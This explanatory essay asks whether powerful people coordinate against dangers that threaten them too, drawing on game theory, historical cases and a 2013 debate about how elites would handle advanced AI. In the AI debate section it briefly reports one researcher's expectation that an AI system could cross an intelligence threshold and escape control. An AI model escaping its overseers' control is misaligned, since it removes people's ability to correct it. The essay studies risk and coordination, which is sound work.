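# Can Powerful People Be Relied On to Coordinate Against Dangers That Threaten Them Too? Evidence from Financial Crises, Pandemics and Nuclear Weapons

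## The question and where it comes from

Some dangers threaten the people who hold power along with everyone else. A nuclear war would kill presidents and generals, a pandemic can infect a cabinet, and a banking collapse can wipe out bankers' fortunes and careers. Usually no single office-holder can remove such a danger, because several governments, central banks or companies have to act together. The question is whether everyone else can assume that decision-makers will deal with a danger that would hurt them too. If the powerful will do about as well as anyone could, outsiders who worry about the danger can add little and might as well work on something else.

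"Elites" here means the few people whose decisions commit states, central banks, large companies or armed forces, regardless of their merit. A "coordination problem", in the broad sense, is any situation in which several actors must act together to get a result they all prefer. Game theorists distinguish two versions, and whether powerful people can be relied on to coordinate depends largely on which one they face.

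### Two games

Two governments, A and B, can each contribute to preventing a shared disaster or hold back. The first number in each cell measures how good the outcome is for A, and the second measures how good it is for B.

| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A holds back** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Government A scores higher by holding back whatever government B does: 5 against 4 if B contributes, and 1 against 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both hold back and each gets 1 when each could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, whatever their exact values. From highest to lowest, they are the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for cooperating together (4), the punishment for defecting together (1) and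 the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). Joint defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Governments can end up there without being stupid or malicious, as long as each prefers free riding, which means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it.

Now suppose a government that holds back while the other contributes gets 2 instead of 5, because one government's effort only softens the disaster.

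| | B contributes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A holds back** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

*The Stag Hunt*, an introduction to the game on the web forum LessWrong, gives these payoffs for two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Contributing is now the better choice if the other side contributes (4 against 2), and holding back is better if the other side holds back (1 against 0), so joint success and joint failure are both stable. This is a coordination game, and A needs confidence that B will contribute. If A puts the chance of that at p, contributing is worth 4p and holding back is worth 2p + (1 − p), so contributing is the better choice when p is above one third.

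In the first game a promise to contribute matters only if somebody can enforce it, while in the second it only has to be believable. People who rely on self-preservation are in effect hoping that a large enough danger lowers the payoff for holding back alone, and so turns the first game into the second.

Even early on, real people did not follow the first table's logic. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that this proved nothing about a game played once. When a game repeats with no known end, he noted, it is an equilibrium strategy to cooperate until the other side defects and then never cooperate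 again. Finance ministers who expect to meet for years are in a similar position, but leaders facing a single irreversible gamble may not be.

### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked LessWrong's readers, "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He was asking about AI at or above the human level, and "just fine" meant without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary.

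He had four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed that AI was around the corner had not taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, among other things. And AI might arrive suddenly, with little time to prepare. Against these he set an argument for hope, whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks. It has three steps:

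1. Visible signals will come before human-level AI. New ideas often take years of small adjustments to pay off, and performance in vision, speech and games has mostly risen along smooth curves.
2. If the signals come, elites will take safety measures. They did so against asteroids, and they spend large sums on climate change, where their own interests point towards action less clearly than they do with AI.
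3. If elites take safety measures, the measures will suffice. Leaders can find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems may help to solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser put this forward for the sake of argument. He called it rough and not deductively valid, and said that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. He also objected to each step. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would come, wrote that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning, and expected their safety measures to fall short. Even mild doubts about each step compound. Someone who gives the first step a 90% chance of holding, and each of the other two an 80% chance if the steps before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 58% chance.

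The second step relies on the self-interest of the powerful, and one reader of the post disputed that step. He argued that whoever is cautious gives up money, pride or the chance to publish first, while the whole world suffers the consequences of recklessness, so incentives are as badly aligned for AI as for climate change. He thought the first table above still described the players' situation.

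To help settle this, Muehlhauser asked readers which past events resembled AI risk in important ways. His candidates were nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms), nanotechnology, the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 crisis and large wars. Some of these put powerful people in danger directly, while others mostly hurt people with little power.

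### "Probably not"

Muehlhauser's own answer, in the follow-up post *Elites and AI*, was "probably not", though he thought the question worth more investigation. He and two interns had collected opinions already stated by people in and around the field. He warned, with good reason, that the collection was not representative of any particular group and was not meant as strong evidence about who was right. Two of the people he quoted worked for MIRI, and one reader pointed out that the Yudkowsky remark he included was about competing AI systems and had no obvious bearing on elites. The arguments are still useful because one can identify where they differ.

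One of those points is which game leaders are in. The economist James Miller imagined American and Chinese military projects that can each go slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes it less likely that the world is destroyed. But if the United States knows that China will go slowly, it may speed up for a much better chance of being first, and if it expects China to hurry, it will hurry too. Miller called this a prisoner's dilemma. Anna Salamon of MIRI saw something closer to a coordination game. She said that somebody would have profited if Germany had got the atomic bomb and won the war, whereas nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so there is a lot of incentive to solve the problem together. Miller and Salamon agree about how bad the catastrophe would be, but differ on how much a winner gains if it does not happen and how likely haste is to cause it. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's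 assumptions extreme and unlikely, but Muehlhauser found no explanation of why.

Miller also made a stranger argument, that a danger shared by all would encourage investors to be reckless. If a racehorse has poor odds but the world will end if it loses, a gambler who knows this should bet everything on it, because he will either win or have no use for the money. This holds for someone whose own stake does not change the odds, which may describe an ordinary shareholder. It applies much less well to the head of an AI company, who has a say in whether the risk is taken at all.

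Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected every hard problem of controlling AI to come after slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so that people would have learned along the way. The cryptographer Wei Dai accepted that AI would progress steadily and that control would seem to improve too, but he still expected some system to cross a threshold of intelligence and escape. He thought elites might try to slow AI down at the last minute but would probably be too late. Both men assumed there would be warning signs, but they disagreed about whether success in controlling weaker systems is good evidence about stronger ones.

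The fullest defence of elites as people came from Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He noted that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used in war, although more than 10,000 existed. He also argued that information about dangers becomes easier to get over time, that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that AI threatens people now alive, which gives even leaders who care nothing for the distant future a motive to act. The point about rationality looks like the weakest, since people who are good at winning power in one field may not have good judgement about an unfamiliar danger in another. A study of past dangers can test only the last point, about leaders' motive to act.

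MIRI asked Sinick to begin such a study. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives his first findings (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work). He and Muehlhauser settled on six features that would make a past case a good comparison:

- the threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time;
- the world has very little experience of it;
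- a good outcome may take difficult global coordination;
- preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to succeed;
- failure would be a global disaster.

The test of personal incentives rules out many of the candidates. Climate change mostly fails it, because the expected harm falls on poor people in poor countries. Smallpox also fails, at least if the incentive has to be fear, because countries already free of the disease wanted to stop paying for vaccination, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968. The 2008 financial crisis partly passes. It hurt a broad range of people, apparently including many in power, but it threatened the lives of almost none of them, and some key figures collected large bonuses. Sinick, the optimist of the earlier post, concluded that the bad decisions before the crash were a "small but significant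 challenge" to the view that policy-makers will handle AI successfully. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fully passes. Sinick thought the way leaders handled it counts against them, even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only about 1%.

All of this rests on limited research. Sinick's impressions of 2008 came from a single book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI described his view of Cuba as a guess that nobody should take too seriously until it had been properly investigated. It is also unclear how far any such analogy applies to AI.

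### Prevention, containment and reform

Whether elites coped with a danger depends on what counts as coping. Coping can mean prevention (acting before harm appears), containment (acting once harm is visible) or reform (changing the rules afterwards). The same people may manage one of these and fail at another.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), treat prevention and response as separate layers of defence. Prevention happens in advance and lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe already under way grows into a severe global one. The last layer is resilience, humanity's capacity to survive and rebuild. They also note that a sound prevention policy may never take effect because each party would rather free ride.

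In *Leadership in Times of Crisis*, Boin, Kuipers and Overdijk define crisis management as the activities that minimise a crisis's impact, which they measure by the damage to people, critical infrastructure and public institutions. By that measure, a government can do well at containing a disaster it should have prevented.

*Public Leadership in Times of Crisis* (2003) argues that crises do less to clear the way for reform than people often think, mainly because the demands of leading through a crisis conflict with those of effective reform. Even if a crisis discredits the old rules, a minister who has spent months assuring the public that the system is sound is badly placed to announce that it needs replacing.

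The distinction between preventing a crisis and responding to one affects how the 2013 findings should be interpreted. Sinick's criticism of the people in charge in 2008 was that they failed to recognise the problem, coordinate and prevent it. This criticism doesn't cover how well central banks responded once the crash had begun. On the Cuban missile crisis, he listed poor decisions before and during the crisis, yet it ended without a nuclear war.

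Which kind of success matters depends on the danger. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems whom Muehlhauser also quoted, recalled a quip he credited to Churchill, that Americans invariably do the right thing after examining every alternative. Joy warned that with the new technologies, waiting until the end to do the right thing might mean losing the chance to do it at all. Elites who prevent badly but contain and reform well may be good enough for bank failures, since there will be another chance to do better, but they are not good enough for a danger that allows no second attempt. Shulman's second step does not specify which kind of "visible signal" it means. The signal could be a rising curve on a chart or an accident with casualties, and leaders who would respond to the accident may well ignore the chart.

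### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use game theory to work out which outcomes are stable once the payoffs are fixed, but not to find out what payoffs a particular president or chief executive perceives, which is what Miller and Salamon disagreed about. Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time and see how behaviour changes, but the stakes are small and the participants seldom hold positions of power.

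Histories of financial crises, pandemics and nuclear confrontations show how real elites acted when their own money or lives were at risk. But the cases differ in dozens of ways at once, and historians know how each one ended, which makes it easy to mistake a lucky decision for a wise one. Counting outcomes across many treaties or crises guards against picking only convenient cases. However, the count can't include a catastrophe that would have left nobody to record it, so it can make the odds look better than they were.

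The way AI company heads and governments have acted since 2013 is direct evidence on Muehlhauser's question, not an analogy. The record is short and the outcome is still open. It can show whether leaders act on warnings, which is Shulman's second step, but not yet whether their actions are enough.

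## Whether self-preservation is enough to make the powerful act

Optimists about elites don't have to assume they are altruistic, because hardly any goal is as widely shared as staying alive. A president may care nothing for strangers or for people not yet born, and still not want to die in a nuclear war or watch his children die in a plague. If the danger is large enough to reach him, he has a selfish reason to prevent it. So do his ministers, his generals, his voters and the leader of the rival country.

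*Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) includes a version of this argument based on willingness to pay. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, had lowered his estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe this century from 20% to 1%. He had taken the first figure on trust from his colleague Toby Ord and reached the second by working it out himself. He said that even if Americans cared about nobody abroad and nobody in the future, they would still be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. So if the risk is high anyway, something must have gone "wildly wrong" with people's decisions.

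The calculation uses the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one person lives who would have died. American agencies use figures of about this size to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. For the whole country and one percentage point of extinction risk, this gives

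300 million people × $10 million × 0.01 = $30 trillion,

or $100,000 per American. Nobody could actually collect that much. Economists usually measure willingness to pay for risks of around 1 in 10,000, and many people who would pay $1,000 to remove such a risk do not have $100,000 to remove one a hundred times larger. But even if the figure is ten times too high, it is far more than any government spends on preventing such catastrophes.

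MacAskill also argued that people rarely accept more than a 0.1% to 1% risk of death in ordinary life, and that new technologies rarely kill large numbers of people, which he took to mean that societies are on the whole too cautious about them. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was not convinced. He thought the United States should arguably have done more to stop itself and others from building huge nuclear arsenals, and that 99% confidence in getting through such a chaotic century was far too high. MacAskill did concede that countries do incredibly stupid things against their own interest in wartime or something like it, and he put 90% of the remaining risk there. So by his own account, self-preservation is least dependable when leaders are fighting each other.

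MacAskill has kept the core of the argument. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, from Forethought, the research group where he published his 2025 essays, argues that it would take a major failure for existential risk to be high, because most people really don't want to die. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses this argument to decide what altruists should work on. Since most people already care far more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about how good the distant future is, he expects at least some ways of improving the distant future to be much more neglected. He concludes that working on survival and improving the distant future are of roughly similar priority.

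### The same arithmetic, used as a complaint

Carl Shulman, whose three-step argument Muehlhauser borrowed in 2013, later did a similar calculation with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They asked whether the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't count.

They started from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world has fewer than 9 billion, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

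Next they considered a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, testing waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They assumed it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which over 330 million people saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
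- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. About $510 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

On these assumptions, the package's benefits easily exceed its cost. If it cut the risk by half a percentage point, which Shulman and Thornley thought more reasonable, the benefits would be more than five times the cost. The size of the cut is the least certain number here, because there is no record of prevented global catastrophes from which to estimate it. On their cautious assumptions, the benefits would no longer exceed the cost if the cut were below about 0.06 percentage points.

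The government spent far less than this. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019, and the world's spending on catastrophic risks from AI, when they wrote a few years later, at less than $100 million a year. These figures make it harder to infer from people's willingness to pay that the danger is being dealt with. MacAskill reasons that people will probably deal with the danger because they want to live, but Shulman and Thornley argue that, despite this desire, their government is failing to buy cheap protection.

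MacAskill gave an answer in an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He valued cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point at over $1 trillion to the United States, but did not expect anyone to spend that much. He used the figure to illustrate the latent desire to reduce the risk, which he expected to turn into action as the signs of danger grew. He noted that others expected the world to be almost totally blindsided. If he is right, low spending before the signs appear is not evidence against him. But then the argument supports containment much more than prevention, and it assumes the signs will come in time.

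The $400 billion package would be worth buying for the United States alone, even if every other country paid nothing. So free riding between governments, the first game in the previous section, can't explain why nobody has bought it. Shulman and Thornley also describe measures that need several governments, such as one that costs $1 trillion for the same tenth of a percentage point. On their cautious numbers, that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a coalition. For the cheaper measures, the problem is within a single country, where the few people who decide don't act on the interest that millions of others have in staying alive.

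### One person's share of the benefit

Shulman and Thornley's own explanation is that a safer world is in many people's interest while working for one is in few people's interest, because whoever does the work bears much of the cost and gets a small part of the benefit. A rough formula shows how small. A leader who cares only about himself gains from acting if

e × d × V + R > C.

Here V is the value he puts on his own life, d is how much he believes his action lowers the chance of the catastrophe, and e is the chance that the catastrophe would kill him if it happened. R is any reward he gets for acting, such as votes or praise, and C is what he personally loses by acting.

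For the package above, e × d is about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. That is worth $5,500 to someone who values his life at the usual $10 million, and $550,000 to a leader who values his own a hundred times as highly. A president might well give up more than that to avoid a difficult year in Congress. That choice could be rational, because almost none of the $646 billion of benefit would go to him.

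The best reply is that d is sometimes much larger. A president deciding whether to launch missiles, or a company head deciding whether to switch on a system that his engineers think may kill everyone, could change the risk by ten percentage points with one choice. On the same numbers, avoiding a ten-point increase is worth $1 million to an ordinary person and $100 million to a leader who values himself a hundredfold. People in power also have families, and some of them care about the country. So self-preservation should work much better at stopping a leader from doing something plainly suicidal than at getting him to pay for years of dull precautions whose effect on his own survival he will never notice.

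### What voters reward

Short terms of office are thought to make this worse. They may change R, if the credit for a precaution goes to a successor or to nobody. But they don't change a leader's interest in survival much, since a former president can still die in a pandemic.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) measured R for floods, storms, fires and earthquakes in the United States. It compared federal spending in about 3,000 counties with the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The method compares each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result. It also removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

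Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. When a county's relief spending over three years rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it.

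Yet preparedness was much better value for money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that increasing preparedness spending by 1%, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle. That is about $7 for each dollar spent, or about $15 if later years are included. The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the first-cycle return could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, so new projects may return less than those already built. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief money also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party, while preparedness money showed no such pattern, as one would expect if politicians know what wins votes.

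The paper's tests suggest that voters undervalue preparedness less because they can't see far ahead, as "myopic" in the title implies, than because it doesn't pay them individually. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when these started and finished within one presidential term. They also ignored collective relief, such as clearing debris, and rewarded only payments to individuals. This is a worse problem for preventing global catastrophes, because longer terms would not fix it and the benefit of preventing extinction is shared by everyone.

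A hurricane in Florida doesn't threaten the president. Healy and Malhotra measured political reward where e is close to zero, so their result leaves open what a leader does when his own life is at stake. But it does mean that his motivation to act would have to come almost entirely from fear, because voters give him little incentive.

### Leaders who expect to be spared

Private protection lowers e. A leader who believes a shelter has a 50% chance of saving him has half as much personal motive to prevent the disaster, even if the shelter wouldn't work. Government bunkers are the obvious modern example, and laboratory games can offer players a similar way to protect themselves.

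In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that one reason societies destroy themselves is that ruling elites are likely to harm everyone else when they can shield themselves from the consequences. In his account, the chiefs of Norse Greenland kept up their herds and prestige while the land deteriorated, and their power only meant that they starved last. He contrasts this with the Netherlands, where rich and poor alike live on land below sea level and the rich cannot move onto the dikes for safety.

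Both cases are more complicated than they sound. Archaeologists have found that the Greenlanders ate more and more seal as conditions worsened, so they were adapting, and a falling market for walrus ivory may have hurt them as much as their chiefs did. The Dutch case is much better evidence that elites will reform after a disaster than that they will prevent one. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low, but the Dutch elite, who lived below sea level with everyone else, began the major works only after the flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the country.

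Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, gives a darker account in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years. He argues that elites competing for wealth and status took more and more from the people and land beneath them, until the society was so weak that a drought or an invasion could destroy it. Ordinary people were often better off afterwards, and skeletons suggest that many grew taller after the fall of Rome. If that is right, rulers brought on collapse even though they had the most to lose from it, because each of them gained by taking a little more. Diamond's elites, by contrast, were too safe to care. The evidence for Kemp's account is thin in places, because researchers have to guess at wealth in the distant past from houses and graves. Some very unequal societies also lasted for many centuries.

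Optimists have a good argument that self-preservation will make the powerful act against extinction-level risks, because they would have nowhere good to hide. A billionaire who survived a nuclear winter would still lose his company, his doctors and most of the people he could pay to work for him. The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, mostly far from the powerful.

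### Profit and disbelief

Some powerful people gain from the dangerous activity itself, which raises C. By the arithmetic above, a founder who values his own life at $1 billion should accept an extra percentage point of risk of death for any gain above $10 million. Many business decisions are worth more than that to the person making them. The gain can also be bureaucratic. Wiblin gave the example of biological weapons. The United States largely gave them up because it was worried about them, but the Soviet Union, as he understood it, kept its programme going because of odd incentives inside its bureaucracy.

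Disbelief lowers d, and can do so even if most leaders judge well. Suppose the true risk of some project is 10%, and five company heads honestly estimate it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average is correct. But if each goes ahead when their own estimate is below 5%, one will, and one may be enough to cause the disaster. Other things equal, the people who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to take the risk, which Shulman and Thornley call a winner's curse. Self-preservation doesn't stop the head who estimates 2%, who wants to live as much as the others do but expects to survive.

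The five could tell each other how worried they are, and someone who learns that four equally informed people are more worried than he is should become more worried. This is probably the most promising way to overcome disbelief, and it is why published evidence about a danger matters. But it works only if the optimist trusts the others to be honest, and a rival who says "this is too risky for you" has an obvious motive for saying it.

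### London's sewers

Defenders and critics of elites can agree that the powerful act once a danger reaches them personally. A favourite example is the Great Stink, the subject of Stephen Halliday's *The Great Stink of London* (1999). Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54, most of them poor. The Thames was an open sewer throughout this period. By 1856 the engineer Joseph Bazalgette had a plan for intercepting sewers to carry the waste downstream, but his board and the government spent the next two years arguing over where the outfalls should go and who should pay.

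In the hot summer of 1858, the river beside the Houses of Parliament smelled so bad that staff soaked the curtains in chloride of lime. A few weeks of this discomfort led Parliament to act, which two epidemics had not done. In mid-July Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill that removed the government's veto over the plan and let the board borrow £3 million. It became law on 2 August, less than three weeks later.

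That reading is mostly fair, though members of Parliament were afraid as well as uncomfortable. The leading theory then was that foul air caused disease, so they thought they were breathing in cholera. They were wrong about the cause, and it was luck that the remedy for the smell also kept sewage out of much of the drinking water. When cholera came back in 1866, it killed thousands in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet working.

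Before the hot summer, reformers had also campaigned for years, a single board for the whole city had been set up, and an engineer had drawn up plans. Fear among the powerful settled a dispute over an existing plan. If the hot summer had come ten years earlier, Parliament would have been just as frightened but would have had far less to vote for. So even in this case, the strongest evidence that elites act when danger reaches them, the outcome depended on a great deal of earlier work by outsiders.

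And Parliament could act alone. It needed no promise from Paris, and London's ratepayers would repay the loan.

### The vote under threat of revolution

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied a larger concession in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In nineteenth-century Europe, rich men who controlled the state gave the vote to poorer men who could be expected to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich did this to prevent revolution.

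Acemoglu and Robinson's model explains why the rich gave the poor the vote instead of just handing out money. The poor can threaten revolt only now and then, say in one year out of ten, when a bad harvest or a war gives them the chance. In that year the rich will promise to keep paying, but everybody knows they will have no reason to pay in the other nine, so the promise is worth about a tenth of its face value. The vote solves this by letting the poor set taxes in the quiet years too. Oddly, the model also implies that a nearly constant threat can let the rich keep the vote to themselves, because they have to keep paying and so their promises become believable. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might be why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, got welfare payments well before it got full democracy.

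Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is a good example of powerful people acting to protect themselves. It followed riots in the countryside in 1830 and in Bristol and other towns in 1831, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution. A 2015 study by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the rural riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

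Other economists doubt that fear was needed. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many of the rich wanted a wider electorate because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on public goods such as clean water. The second Reform Act, of 1867, also owed much to Disraeli's attempt to outdo the Liberals. Fear and the hope of gain probably both contributed, in proportions that varied from one reform to the next.

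The bigger limitation for coordination is that Acemoglu and Robinson treat the rich as a single player. Each landowner would have preferred the others to make the concessions, and the model doesn't explain how they overcame this. Britain's landowners had a parliament that could bind them all by majority vote, which rival governments and companies lack. The landowners could also placate the people who threatened them by making concessions, which isn't possible with a virus.

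Acemoglu and Robinson's account does add something to the optimists' case, though, because it explains how a concession can outlast the fear that prompted it. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay written a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, describes people's aversion to danger as stronger than many had expected but short-lived once the threat is no longer imminent. The fear in Acemoglu and Robinson's model is also short-lived, but while the rich are still frightened, the poor insist on a change that the rich can't easily take back.

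## When fear of a shared catastrophe makes cooperation stable: the game theory

Unlike London's sewage, most shared dangers need several governments or companies to keep a bargain, and each will be tempted to do a little less than it promised. Scott Barrett, a Columbia University economist who studies treaties, has worked out when fear is enough to overcome that temptation. In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, Barrett (2016) describes how rational players can either cause or prevent a disaster they all want to avoid and could avoid, depending mostly on how precisely they know where the danger begins.

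Economists had usually modelled climate treaties as if harm rose smoothly with pollution. On that assumption, countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and treaties achieve little. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold, a total level of effort to cut pollution below which catastrophe strikes everyone. If all countries know where the threshold lies and the loss is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

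### The temptation to withhold one unit

A version with simple numbers comes from Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The sums are small because they also played the game with students. Ten players can each buy up to 20 units of protection. The first ten cost a player €0.10 each, but these cheap units are not enough to avoid the catastrophe even if everyone buys them all. The rest of the game depends on five quantities:

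- X is what each player loses if the catastrophe happens, here €15.
- c is the cost of one unit of the dearer measures, here €1.
- b is the benefit each player gets from any unit, whoever pays for it, apart from avoiding the catastrophe. Here it is €0.05.
- Qmin and Qmax are the lowest and highest totals at which the threshold might lie, with every value between them equally likely. A total of Qmax is certainly safe.

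Suppose first that everyone knows the threshold is exactly 150 units, or 15 for each of the ten players. If the other nine contribute their 135, the tenth can save €0.95 by withholding one €1 unit, which would have returned him €0.05. But the group then misses the threshold, and he loses €15. Even withholding all 15 units would save him only €5.25, so he contributes his full share, and so does everyone else. No court or inspector is needed because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

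Now suppose the players know only that the threshold lies somewhere between Qmin and Qmax. They have agreed to contribute Qmax in total, and one of them considers withholding a unit. He still saves c − b. The total is now one unit short of certain safety, so the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 1/(Qmax − Qmin), and his expected loss is X/(Qmax − Qmin). He keeps to the agreement if this is at least as large as the saving:

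X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ c − b, or X ≥ (c − b)(Qmax − Qmin).

When this holds, the safe outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Barrett and Dannenberg used four ranges, all centred on 150.

| Threshold lies between | Saving from withholding one unit | Expected loss from withholding it | Is the safe outcome stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 and 155 | €0.95 | €1.50 | Yes |
| 140 and 160 | €0.95 | €0.75 | No |
| 135 and 165 | €0.95 | €0.50 | No |
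| 100 and 200 | €0.95 | €0.15 | No |

Cooperation holds up to a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 units, and collapses completely just beyond it. With a range of 20, each player does better by dropping his six expensive units. If all ten do so, the total falls from 160 to 100, too far below 140 for any single player to close the gap. Even the cheap units then lose money, since each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05 to its buyer.

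This happens even though each player would end up €16 better off if everyone contributed 16 units than if nobody contributed anything. The last unit needed for complete safety costs €1 and is worth €8 to the ten players together, but only €0.80 of that goes to the player who pays for it.

### How large the loss has to be

The one-unit test is not enough when the range is very narrow, because a player who is going to cause the catastrophe anyway may as well withhold everything. If the threshold is known to be 150, the safe outcome is stable only if X is at least €5.25. But the group would gain from avoiding any catastrophe that costs each player more than €2.50. For losses between these two figures, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they know exactly where the threshold is.

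This is because a player who drops out still enjoys the everyday benefits of what the others do. Barrett found this surprising, since one would expect side benefits to help. If those benefits, b, were zero, the gap would disappear, and coordination alone could prevent any catastrophe worth avoiding.

Larger losses give more reason for optimism. If X were €1,000 instead of €15, the safe outcome would stay stable over a range of more than 1,000 units. The prospect of human extinction might have a similar effect. Barrett notes that if countries treated the possible loss as unlimited, they would not need to coordinate at all, because each would put its economy on a war footing whatever the others did. But people don't put an unlimited value even on their own lives, as the American figures for a statistical life show. Whether the safe outcome is stable depends on the loss decision-makers feel,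 which may be much smaller than the loss to their countries, for the reasons in the previous section.

### Not knowing where and not knowing how bad

Uncertainty about the size of the loss harms cooperation much less. Suppose X is equally likely to be €5 or €25. The average is €15, so with a range of 10 a player who withholds a unit still expects to lose €1.50. Barrett assumes that players care only about averages. Players who dislike gambling would probably be even more careful.

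Uncertainty about the threshold's location has a different effect because it makes the risk fall gradually as contributions rise. When the threshold is known, the unit that reaches it prevents the entire catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit reduces the risk by only one percentage point, which is a weak reason to contribute. Uncertainty also raises the total needed for safety, from 150 units to 200 in the widest range, so the group has reason to want more protection even though each player has less reason to provide it.

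Even this is a favourable case, because the range has a hard upper edge beyond which the players are certainly safe, and they can agree to reach it. If the probabilities tail off gradually, as in a bell curve, there is no such edge, and the last units before near-certainty add almost no safety. Coordination then requires a very large loss, few players and little uncertainty. Barrett found that it hardly matters whether the tails are thin or fat.

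According to a London School of Economics blog post, uncertainty about the economic effects of crossing a threshold also weakens coordination. That is right if the uncertainty leads players to disagree about the expected loss. With a range of 10, a player who privately believes that the average loss is €9 expects to lose only €0.90 by withholding a unit, so he withholds it. Barrett's result applies to players who share the same uncertainty.

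For climate change the range is wide. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped at a carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million. On a rough reading of their model, countries would do best as a group to stay at 350, but they can be expected to pass 550 unless the loss is large enough to satisfy the condition. Better science could narrow the range, but the known warning signs of an approaching threshold can be false or missing, and they appear late, when stopping quickly is expensive.

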